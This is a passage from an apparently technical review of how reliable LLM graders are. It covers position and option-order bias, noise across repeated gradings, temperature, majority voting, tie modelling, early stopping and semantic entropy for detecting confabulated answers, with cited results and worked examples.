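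| Summaries, article first, no ties | Zarei and colleagues | 28.0% |
| Summaries, article first, ties allowed | Zarei and colleagues | 37.7% |
| Summaries, article last, no ties | Zarei and colleagues | 45.9% |
| Summaries, article last, four separate criteria, no ties | Zarei and colleagues | 82.2% |
| Same, with ties and written assessments | Zarei and colleagues | 36.4% |

Part of the reason is that the swap disagreement rate depends on both the grader's preference for one position and the quality gap between the responses. A strongly biased grader can therefore look stable when one response in each pair is clearly better, and a mildly biased grader can look unreliable when the responses are close in quality.

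The tie rule and the grader's noise also affect the rate. To compare two graders fairly, an evaluator needs to give them the same pairs, prompt and tie rule, and measure each one's noise with a repeat test. Among the studies here, Norman and colleagues' table comes closest, because its graders all judged the same items with one prompt template. The comparison still holds only for those items and that template.

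### What makes order matter more

The most direct evidence suggests that order affects verdicts more when the two answers are closer in quality. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare GPT-3.5's answers with those of three other models. Its verdict stayed the same when the order was swapped for 98.8% of pairs against the much weaker LLaMA-13B, 73.8% against Vicuna-13B and 67.5% against Claude-v1, the closest to GPT-3.5 in quality. Wang and colleagues similarly found that order strongly affected GPT-4's results when its scores for the two responses differed by one point or less on a ten-point scale, and much less when they differed by three or more. But because those scores came from GPT-4 itself, the gap between them may not match the real difference in quality.

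Harder items also tend to produce more disagreement. The rate was higher on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench for 13 of the 17 graders that Norman and colleagues tested on both. But the benchmarks differ in subject matter and in what their labels measure, so difficulty may not explain the whole increase.

The exceptions suggest that difficulty depends on the grader. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly more stable on JudgeBench, where each matched about 96% of the labels. GPT-4o-mini matched 68% and changed its verdict on 38% of swaps. Stability and accuracy are partly linked by arithmetic. When a pair has one correct answer and a grader's two verdicts differ, at least one must be wrong, so a grader whose verdicts differ on 38% of pairs cannot average more than 81% accuracy across the two orders.

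Order sometimes affects verdicts less in subjects that people consider difficult. Zheng and colleagues found that graders gave the same verdict in both orders 86% of the time for mathematics and for coding, but only 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities. They note that graders were more confident on mathematics and coding, even though their verdicts there were often wrong. A grader's uncertainty about which response is better may therefore predict order effects better than the question's difficulty does.

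Zarei and colleagues' results by criterion fit this explanation. With written assessments and a tie option, median disagreement was 42.7% for informativeness, where graders must decide which facts matter, and 4.0% for fluency. But graders often called fluency a tie in both orders, which counts as agreement. None of these comparisons varied only the grader's uncertainty, so the evidence that uncertainty causes the effect is indirect.

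Position bias also depends heavily on the grader. On the same MT-Bench pairs, Norman and colleagues measured a bias of 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.125 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Small and inexpensive models generally had more bias, but there were exceptions, such as GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 0.013 compared with 0.083 for the larger GPT-5.4.

The prompt can also change how strongly order affects a grader. When Zheng and colleagues asked for two scores instead of a winner, GPT-4's consistency when the answers were swapped fell from 65.0% to 51.2%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 46.2% to 55.0%. Adding three worked examples to the original prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%. The examples also made GPT-3.5 more consistent, but its remaining bias then favoured the second answer instead of the first. An evaluator who changes the prompt should therefore run the swap test again.

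### Possible mechanisms

Researchers know much more about when order effects occur than about what causes them. Zarei and colleagues suggest that a grader falls back on position when it finds little difference in quality but has to choose. This would explain why close pairs produce more reversals, and why a tie option can reduce changes from one winner to the other.

The researchers tried to find which pairs trigger the fallback, but the results were inconclusive. If similarity causes reversals, the reversed pairs should be more alike than the consistent ones. On a standard measure of textual similarity, reversed pairs averaged 0.876 and consistent pairs 0.868, a negligible difference. This is only weak evidence against similarity as the cause, because two summaries can share most of their wording and still differ in quality. The researchers argue that nearly all their pairs were similar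 enough for the fallback to operate.

The fallback explanation also does not explain why a grader prefers one slot over another. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the preference comes from the training data or from the models' left-to-right processing of text, but they did not test either idea. A fixed preference for the first response cannot explain the layout results, because DeepSeek-V3.1 switched to the second slot when the article moved. Proximity to the article describes the pattern better but does not explain it, and GPT-4o-mini was an exception in one layout.

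### Order effects when there is only one response

Pointwise grading has no pair of responses to swap, but its prompts often contain other lists. A rubric may describe what each score from 1 to 5 means and ask the grader to pick the description that fits. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as a multiple-choice question and tests whether graders favour options in particular positions. The study ran six open-weight graders on four datasets of chatbot answers, stories and summaries.

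A swap test can cover both orders of two responses, but five score options have 120 possible orders, too many to try on every item. Xu and colleagues use ten. They start with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and repeatedly move the first option to the end, which gives five orders, then do the same starting from 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Across the ten orders, each score appears exactly twice in each position.

This design separates a preference for a position from a preference for a score. A grader that gives a response a 4 in all ten orders picks each position twice, or 20% of the time. If a grader picks one position more often across many responses, the order of the options must be affecting its scores.

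On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B picked each close to 20% of the time. Changing the temperature barely changed the bias. Telling the graders to ignore the order of the options didn't help, but adding a worked example at each end of the scale reduced the average position effect by about a third.

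The order of the criteria can matter as well. Xu and colleagues used a prompt that asked for separate scores on several criteria, such as coherence and relevance, and moved each criterion through every position in the list. They found a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of grader and criterion. At most, moving a criterion changed its average score by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Shuffling the score options would not remove this effect, so an evaluator who uses such a prompt has to vary the order of the criteria too.

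These shifts can change which response wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate responses per prompt twice, once by their average score over the ten balanced orders and once by their average score over ten calls in the usual order. The top candidate differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the grader and dataset. Some of these differences may only be broken ties, because ten nearly identical calls tend to return the same whole number, while averaging over different orders gives finer scores.

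Compared with ten calls in the usual order, averaging over ten balanced orders also significantly improved the correlation between scores and human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of grader and dataset, mostly for graders with a strong position bias. It did not significantly reduce the correlation in any combination. Ten random orders worked about as well as the balanced ones.

An evaluator may not need all ten orders. For the graders that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%. Repeating a single order ten times gave only 8%, because repeated calls at temperature 0 added little new information.

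## Grading the same item repeatedly

A repeat test gives evaluators the noise baseline needed to interpret a swap test and shows which individual verdicts are unstable.

### Running the test

The evaluator fixes the model version, instructions, order of responses, temperature and reasoning settings, then sends the same prompt several times. Each call must be separate so that the grader cannot see its earlier verdicts, and the evaluator's software must not return a stored reply. A grader that reasons before its verdict has to write new reasoning each time. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the verdict is almost settled once a model has written its reasoning, so resampling only the verdict would miss most of the variation.

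The evaluator then reduces each reply to a label or score. Unusable replies should get their own category, since dropping them could make the grader look more consistent than it is.

Suppose ten calls return seven verdicts for A, two for B and one tie. The minority share, the fraction of verdicts that differ from the most common one, is 30%, and self-consistency is the remaining 70%. (Researchers also use "self-consistency" for the practice of taking the majority answer.) Both figures describe a single item, and they help an evaluator find the items with the least stable verdicts. They don't depend on how the other verdicts are spread, so seven As and three Bs would give the same figures. Entropy does depend on the spread, and is 0.88 bits for the 7–3 split and 1.16 bits for the 7–2–1 split.

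The minority share can understate the chance that a second run would change the verdict. If a grader picks A with probability 0.7, its minority share over many calls is 30%, but two single calls disagree 42% of the time. The minority share also tends to be too low when there are few calls. With three calls, its expected value for this grader is only 21%. The share of pairs of calls that disagree has an expected value of 42% for any number of calls, provided there are two or more.

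### Statistics for a whole set of items

Krippendorff's alpha summarises agreement across many items in one number:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between two verdicts on the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two verdicts drawn from the whole pool regardless of item. Alpha is 1 if repeats always agree and 0 if verdicts on the same item are no more alike than verdicts on different items.

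In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) prefer Krippendorff's alpha to raw agreement because, like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance agreement. Alpha also works with more than two runs and with missing verdicts, and for ordered scores the evaluator can weight a three-point difference more heavily than a one-point difference.

For numerical scores, a common alternative is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between responses and not from differences between repeats:

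ICC = between-response variance / (between-response variance + within-response variance).

Yagubyan had two small OpenAI graders score each of 58 responses 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Repeated scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a single score has a margin of error of about ±1.2 points. If two responses are graded once each and score 8 and 9, that is weak evidence that the second is better.

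Both coefficients depend on the items as well as the grader. Yagubyan's responses were nearly all good, averaging more than 9 out of 10, so scores varied little between responses and even modest noise lowered the ICC. If the responses' scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the ICC would be about 0.92 with the same noise. Evaluators comparing graders should therefore use the same items for all of them and report the standard deviation of repeated scores alongside the ICC.

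### How much verdicts vary

Yagubyan also had the two graders compare pairs of responses to 29 tasks in ten categories. Each pair had one response from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, and each grader compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean minority share | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median minority share | 4% | 6% |
| Highest minority share | 46% | 56% |
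| Tasks with a minority share above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Tasks with no dissenting verdict | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |

The mean is close to 14% for both graders, but a minority of tasks accounts for most of it. The unstable tasks were mainly in coding, writing and reasoning, although the differences between categories were not statistically significant, with only two to four tasks in each. The highest figure was 56%, on a task where the most common verdict received only 22 of 50 votes. A figure above 50% is possible because the graders could declare ties.

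From a mean minority share of 13.6%, Yagubyan estimates that a 100-question benchmark graded once would contain about 14 incorrect outcomes. But the minority share counts verdicts that differ from the grader's own majority verdict, which may itself be wrong. It can also understate how much two runs would differ, since either run can depart from the majority. A mean of 13.6% implies that between 14 and 24 of 100 verdicts would change from one run to the next.

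Yagubyan randomised the order of the responses in every call, so these were not strict repeat tests, and the minority shares include position effects as well as noise. For the grader in the running example, the minority share is 12% if A is always first and 27% if B is always first, but about 43% if the order is random. A grader that always chose the first response would have a minority share near 50% under this design, compared with zero if the order were fixed.

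The study cannot cleanly separate position bias from a grader's preference for its own model family, because it uses "A" for both the first slot and GPT-4o-mini's response. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, A won the majority on 21 of 29 tasks, which the study treats as evidence of position bias. Yagubyan acknowledges that the model-family preference could explain part of that result.

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight graders three times each. On SummaC, where the grader decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. On MT-Bench comparisons, alpha was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 respectively, all well below the 0.8 that researchers commonly treat as good agreement. Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench items, so pairs of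 its runs agreed on at most about 74% of items on average.

Reliability also depended on the criterion. When scoring summaries from 1 to 5, the DeepSeek and Qwen models were fairly consistent on coherence and factual consistency but very inconsistent on fluency. If most of the summaries were about equally fluent, that lack of variety could explain part of the result, as with the ICC.

### Repeated grading with a rubric

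Newer and much stronger graders also vary. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote follow-up papers to published research, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 graded 52 of these papers four times each. The graders answered a long list of specific questions about each paper. A paper passed the integrity check, for example, only if it passed every question about fabricated or unverifiable claims.

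| Same result in all four runs | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to an individual integrity question | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Answer to an individual question about the research goals | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Passing the integrity check | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Overall grade of the submission | 86.5% | 57.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual questions but less consistent on the decisions based on them. Lee and colleagues explain this by the all-or-nothing rule, under which a changed answer alters the outcome only if the submission passes every other question. Claude Opus 5.5's changed answers appear to have decided the outcome more often. Evaluators should therefore measure the consistency of the result they plan to report.

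GPT-6 Astra also gave the same result every time on whether a submission was both honest and complete, but it failed all 52 submissions on that combined test. A grader that fails every submission will always have perfect raw agreement.

Agreement across four runs is a stricter standard than agreement across two. A grader that returns one of two verdicts with probability 0.9 gives the same verdict in both of two runs 82% of the time, but in all four of four runs only 66% of the time. Evaluators can compare agreement rates only if the rates are based on the same number of runs.

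### The effect of temperature

Norman and colleagues found near-perfect repeat agreement on MT-Bench, even for a small Qwen 3 model. Temperature and reasoning may explain part of the gap between their results and Haldar and Hockenmaier's. Norman and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and limited reasoning, while Haldar and Hockenmaier sampled their graders' outputs, and two of their three graders were reasoning models.

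Lowering the temperature makes verdicts more repeatable without strengthening the grader's preference. If a grader that answers with a single token gives the less common verdict 30% of the time at temperature 1, it gives that verdict about 0.02% of the time at temperature 0.1. An evaluator who wants to measure a grader's uncertainty should therefore not lower the temperature before sampling, though lowering it may be reasonable if the only goal is reproducible labels.

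When Yagubyan repeated the pairwise test ten times per task at temperature 0, the mean minority share fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining minority share to rounding and batching on OpenAI's servers. But position bias could also produce it if the order still varied at random, as in the main test. On one task, GPT-4.1-mini's minority share reached 50%, which is what a grader that always chose the same slot would produce.

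Pointwise grading avoids this ambiguity. For *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score 200 outputs per task ten times each at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. Repeated scores for the same output still varied, with an average standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the metric. Scores from three different graders varied two to four times as much, so repeating one grader revealed only the smaller source of variation.

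Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that switching off sampling also makes graders less accurate, but their evidence is thin. On SummaC, accuracy without sampling was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points below the average single run, a difference no larger than one standard deviation across runs.

### How many repeats are needed

A few identical verdicts are weaker evidence of stability than they appear to be. If each call has probability d of dissenting, the chance that k independent calls all agree is (1 − d)ᵏ. To find the highest dissent probability that is still compatible with k unanimous verdicts at 95% confidence, the evaluator sets this chance to 0.05 and solves for d:

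d = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

| Unanimous verdicts | Highest compatible probability of dissent |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |

Three or four unanimous verdicts on an item are too few to rule out that the grader would usually return a different verdict. Five are enough, but the grader could still return a different verdict up to 45% of the time. These figures are upper limits for one item considered alone, not likely values. If a grader is stable on most items in a set, five unanimous verdicts on one of them probably mean that it is stable on that item too.

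Split votes are also hard to interpret. With ten calls and no ties, a split must be at least 9–1 to show that the grader prefers either response, using a standard two-sided test at the 5% level. An 8–2 split is therefore compatible with a grader that chooses at random. With 50 calls, the same test requires at least 33 votes on one side.

Finding the grader's usual verdict takes fewer calls than measuring its dissent probability. Yagubyan repeatedly drew smaller samples from the 50 recorded verdicts on each task and checked whether their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time. Three verdicts were enough to reach 90% on average, and 11 to reach 95%.

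The number of verdicts needed averages 11 but varies widely between tasks. On the 14 tasks with an average minority share below 10%, three verdicts matched the full majority 95% of the time. On the other 15 tasks, it took 15 verdicts to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. Eleven repeats are therefore more than most easy items need, but not enough for the most ambiguous ones. Yagubyan suggests screening every item with 5 to 10 calls and then making 20 to 50 on the ambiguous ones.

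For an accurate benchmark average, grading new items usually helps more than regrading old ones. With the variances from Yagubyan's pointwise test, the standard error of the average is about 0.09 points for 100 responses scored once and 0.11 points for 50 responses scored twice.

### Majority voting

The simplest way to combine repeated verdicts is to take the most common one. The table shows how often the majority matches the grader's more likely verdict, assuming two options and independent calls.

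| Probability of the preferred verdict in one call | 1 call | 3 calls | 11 calls | 51 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 78% | 92% | over 99% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 65% | 75% | 93% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 57% | 63% | 76% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated gradings of the same item requires few samples when the grader gives one verdict much more often than the other, and many when its verdicts are split almost evenly. Adding samples makes the result more accurate only if the more frequent verdict is right; otherwise, it makes the wrong result more likely.

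Taking a majority vote over repeated calls can lower accuracy across a set of items. Suppose a grader is right 90% of the time on half the items and 40% of the time on the other half. A single call is right 65% of the time on average, while a vote over 11 calls is right about 62% of the time. As the number of calls grows, accuracy falls towards 50%, because the grader is right more often than wrong on only half the items.

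In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test on SummaC, voting improved balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Grader | Average single run | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% |

The gains of 1.2 to 2.5 points are useful, but they require three times as many calls, and the choice of grader mattered far more. One run of Qwen3-32B was more accurate than three runs of either of the other two graders.

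Dadkhahi and colleagues found that extra votes can also lower accuracy. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare responses with ties allowed, making half the calls in each order. Going from 4 calls to 12 improved the accuracy of majority voting on both of their translation tasks but lowered it on all six RewardBench 2 tasks. On the factuality task, accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.4%. Extra votes would be expected to lower accuracy if the grader's most likely verdict is wrong on many items, possibly including pairs that are truly tied.

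### Using more of the distribution

A majority vote discards the size of the majority. Numerical scores can be averaged instead. Suppose a grader gives one response an 8 in 60% of calls and a 9 in the rest, and gives another response an 8 in 60% of calls and a 6 in the rest. The two responses tie on the most common score (the mode), which is 8 for both, but the first wins on the mean, 8.4 to 7.2.

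*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two rules using four graders and human-labelled pairs from RewardBench and MT-Bench. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored single responses from 1 to 9 without written reasoning, using the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%.

When the grader scores each response separately, most of the mean's advantage over the most common score comes from ties. GPT-4o's most common scores were equal on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and on those pairs the mean picked the better response 72% of the time. On the remaining pairs the two rules were about equally accurate. The advantage disappears when the grader chooses between two responses, because both rules pick the response with a probability above one half.

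Wang, Zhang and Choi read the score probabilities directly from the model. Evaluators who cannot do this can estimate the same mean, with some noise, by averaging the scores from repeated calls. Direct reading can miss some of the variation when a grader reasons before scoring. In their tests, writing an explanation before the score cut the average spread of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench from about 10% of the scale to 4%. However, they generated only one explanation per prompt, so the narrower spread leaves out the variation that other explanations would have produced, which repeated calls would include.

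### Modelling ties

Ties need separate treatment because small changes to the prompt can alter how often a grader returns them. Dadkhahi and colleagues tried three slightly different prompts on the same translation pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's tie rate ranged from 12.4% to 37.6%. A majority vote counts these ties as reported, without correcting for the effect of the prompt.

Their alternative learns from labelled examples how to interpret a grader's vote counts. From each set of votes it calculates two quantities, one for how far A leads B and one for how common ties are. It converts them into probabilities for the three possible labels:

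P(A) = eᵘ / Z, P(B) = e⁻ᵘ / Z, P(tie) = eʰ / Z,

where u grows with A's lead, h depends on the share of ties, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method then picks the label with the lowest expected error, counting a reversed winner as twice as bad as confusing a win with a tie.

Suppose 12 calls give A five votes, B four and ties three. A majority vote picks A, as it would if the votes were nine, zero and three. With one plausible choice of parameters (h = 0 and eᵘ = (votes for A + 1) / (votes for B + 1)), the first set of votes gives probabilities of 0.40 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.33 for a tie. The expected error is 0.88 for picking A and 0.67 for declaring a tie, so the method declares a tie. The second set gives A a probability of 0.90, and the method picks A.

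With 12 calls, this method reached 56.6% accuracy on the factuality task, compared with 42.4% for majority voting, and it beat voting on all eight tasks. The comparison somewhat favours this method because it used labels that voting did not have, but its error levelled off after only about 60 to 80 labelled examples on the two tasks that Dadkhahi and colleagues examined most closely. Parameters fitted on one task did not always work on another, so an evaluator may need new labels for each kind of item.

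### Stopping early

Most items need few calls and some need many, so an evaluator can decide when to stop as the verdicts arrive. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) grade each pair once in each order and stop as soon as one response has more votes. If the votes are tied, they grade the pair in both orders again, up to 24 calls.

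They tested early stopping on search results and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using three unnamed models. It matched the accuracy of a majority vote over all 24 calls while using 81% fewer calls on average. On the answer pairs, two models needed fewer than four calls on average, while the third needed 9.4 because its verdicts were inconsistent after a swap much more often.

A second version asks the grader how confident it is and uses the reply to lower the maximum number of calls for some pairs. This reduced the average to about three calls, with a small loss of accuracy.

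The method relies on a finding by Vardasbi and colleagues. For 94% to 99% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, their graders gave the same verdict across 12 repeats in at least one of the two orders. For these pairs, the verdict that first takes the lead is very likely to keep it. But Vardasbi and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1, which makes verdicts much more repeatable, so the finding may not hold for graders with a higher default temperature.

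In the running example, which has only two possible verdicts, the rule amounts to repeating the swap until both orders agree. This returns A 73% of the time and B 27% of the time. A majority over all 24 calls would return A about 75% of the time, B about 11%, and a tie otherwise. Early stopping would save about three-quarters of the calls on this pair but more than double the chance of returning B.

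Stopping early also distorts the votes as a measure of uncertainty, because every sequence that stops before the limit ends with two matching verdicts. An evaluator who wants to report minority vote shares as well as winners should grade at least a random sample of the items a fixed number of times.

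## How repeated sampling estimates semantic uncertainty

A grader picks from a short list of labels, so an evaluator can compute the entropy of its repeated verdicts by counting how often each label appears. Much of the research on using this kind of entropy to predict errors comes from open-ended question answering, where a model can word the same answer in many ways. Most of the evidence below therefore concerns models that answer questions rather than models that grade.

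### Separating meaning from wording

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, so the probability of a single answer is split among its different wordings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three texts is 0.94 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). But the first two texts mean the same thing, and merging them leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.33 nats. If the second text had been "Rome", there would be nothing to merge and the entropy would stay at 0.94.

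Semantic uncertainty is how widely a model's probability is spread over different meanings, ignoring differences of wording. Kuhn and colleagues measure it with semantic entropy, the entropy of the distribution over meanings, which they estimate in four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put answers that mean the same thing into one group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
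4. Compute the entropy of the group probabilities.

In symbols, the semantic entropy for a question x is

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x),

where the sum runs over the meanings c, and p(c | x) is the total probability of all the texts that express meaning c.

The second step groups answers by entailment. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers share a group only if each entails the other. The check includes the question, because "Paris" makes the same claim as the full sentence only when it is read as a reply to the question. Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model trained to recognise entailment. On 300 pairs they labelled by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time for one set of questions and 95.5% for another. Each new answer needs comparing with only one member of each existing group, so ten answers require at most 45 comparisons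 in each direction.

The third step needs the probability of each sampled text, but long answers have lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of 0.11, while two such tokens have 0.64. Researchers often correct for this by using the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.8 in both cases. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, adopt this correction but concede that it has little theoretical justification. They then rescale the group totals to add up to 1.

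They also offer a simpler version, discrete semantic entropy, for models that do not reveal token probabilities. It replaces each group's probability with the share of samples in the group. Suppose ten sampled answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The estimate is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, the count-based version predicted errors about as well as the version that uses probabilities.

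### Why the spread of answers predicts errors

Each sampled answer is a draw from the model's distribution over meanings. With enough independent draws, the share of answers with a given meaning approaches that meaning's probability, so repeated sampling can estimate the distribution without access to the model's internals.

Using this distribution to predict errors also assumes that a model without a settled answer tends to give sampled answers that differ in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues found this pattern when they drew ten answers per question from the 30-billion-parameter OPT model. On trivia questions, the ten answers averaged 1.89 distinct meanings when the model answered correctly and 3.89 when it did not. On questions about a supplied passage, the averages were 1.27 and 1.77.

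Part of the link between disagreement and error is arithmetic, as it is for graders. If ten sampled answers to a question with one right answer fall into groups of six, three and one by meaning, at most 60% of them can be right.

Farquhar and colleagues ran the best-known test of the method, on models from 2023. They tested six open-weight models on 400 questions from each of five sets (trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and mathematical word problems). They withheld the passages that accompany some questions because the models made too few errors when given them. For each question, they sampled ten answers to compute the entropy and one more at low temperature to represent the model's best answer.

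Each method's score was its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1.

| Method | Average AUROC over 30 combinations |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over texts, without grouping | 0.691 |
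| A classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

Grouping by meaning added about 0.10 to the AUROC. The method still ranked the right answer as more uncertain than the wrong one in about a fifth of pairs.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect only confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, the model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning and consistent errors learned from false training data. Their AUROC still counts those errors, so they treat it as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

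In the University of Oxford's press release for the paper, *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Sebastian Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He added that AI's most dangerous failures occur when a system does something bad confidently and systematically.

### From answers to verdicts

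When a grader has a fixed set of verdicts, the labels are the groups, and the entropy of the repeated votes is discrete semantic entropy over verdicts. Seven votes for A and three for B give

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61 nats,

which is the 0.88 bits that the same split gave for the repeat test. An evaluator who runs a repeat test therefore already has the data for this estimate.

Research on question answering supports treating fixed labels this way. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) note that semantic entropy is functionally equivalent to the entropy of repeated answers when the answers are discrete. They gave 130 prompts to each of four models from OpenAI and Anthropic and sampled five responses per prompt. The AUROC of the entropy ranged from 0.643 for GPT-4o to 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

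It also varied by task, from 0.656 for multiple-choice questions and 0.680 for mathematics to 0.963 for following formatting rules. But responses to the formatting tasks were labelled by whether they obeyed the rule, so the entropy already included a check for correctness. The two lower figures are a better guide to what an evaluator can expect without such a check.

With five calls and two labels, the estimate can take only three values: 0 for a 5–0 split, 0.50 for 4–1 and 0.67 for 3–2. Arana and colleagues argue that the most informative distinction is between full agreement and any disagreement, which five samples can already show.

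Verdict entropy measures a grader's semantic uncertainty only under three conditions.

The assumption that the labels capture the relevant meaning is plausible when the evaluator needs to know only which response wins, but less plausible for scores. A grader that splits its calls evenly between 7 and 8 has the same entropy, 0.69 nats, as one that splits them evenly between 1 and 10, because entropy ignores the distance between labels. For numerical scores, the standard deviation is usually more informative.

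**The sampling reflects the model's distribution.** As in a repeat test, lowering the temperature hides uncertainty. For a grader that answers with a single token, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 would reduce the entropy from the 0.61 nats above to 0.43. Rules that discard improbable tokens before sampling have a similar effect, and Farquhar and colleagues used two such rules.

The temperature that best predicts errors may not be the one the grader normally uses. Of the temperatures Kuhn and colleagues tried, 0.5 gave the highest AUROC on trivia questions, because higher temperatures produced more varied but less accurate answers. An evaluator can reasonably tune the temperature to predict errors, but the samples then no longer estimate the entropy of the grader's distribution at its usual temperature.

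The prompt also determines which distribution the evaluator samples, so repeated calls in one order estimate the entropy for that order only. A score that uses both orders must combine the two distributions.

**The quantity wanted is the grader's uncertainty.** Verdict entropy does not estimate the probability that the preferred response is better. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, make the distinction precise by dividing a model's total uncertainty into two parts:

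total uncertainty = H(p) + average of KL(p ‖ p′).

Here p is the model's distribution over meanings, and p′ is the distribution of another model that is also plausible given the training data. H(p) is the semantic entropy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much p differs from p′, and the average weights each plausible model by its plausibility.

Suppose a grader prefers A with probability 0.95 and the only plausible alternative model prefers A with probability 0.2. The semantic entropy is 0.20 nats, while the divergence is 1.34 nats. Repeated calls to the first grader estimate only the entropy, no matter how many calls the evaluator makes. Estimating the divergence directly would require a range of plausible models, which is very hard to obtain for models with billions of parameters.

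Even a perfect estimate of semantic entropy may reflect something other than error. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe such measures as indicators of semantic diversity and point out that a question may have many acceptable answers. One question in their test sets has 722 acceptable answers. Similarly, when a grader compares two equally good responses and has no tie option, an even split of its votes may be the most reasonable result.

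### Reasons behind a unanimous verdict

A verdict label leaves out the grader's reasons, which may contradict each other. Suppose ten calls all prefer A. In five of them, the grader writes that B gets a date wrong. In the other five, it writes that B's date is right but its explanation is too short. The verdict entropy is 0, even though the grader is inconsistent about the date. Entropy computed over the two reasons would be 0.69 nats. The inconsistency matters if a developer uses the grader's reasons to correct B, and it may also mean the verdict is unreliable.

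Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tested whether disagreement among rationales can help identify wrong answers. They studied medical multiple-choice questions, not grading. Their system sampled eight answers to each question, each with a written rationale. When all eight answers matched, the entropy over answers was 0, even though some of these answers were wrong.

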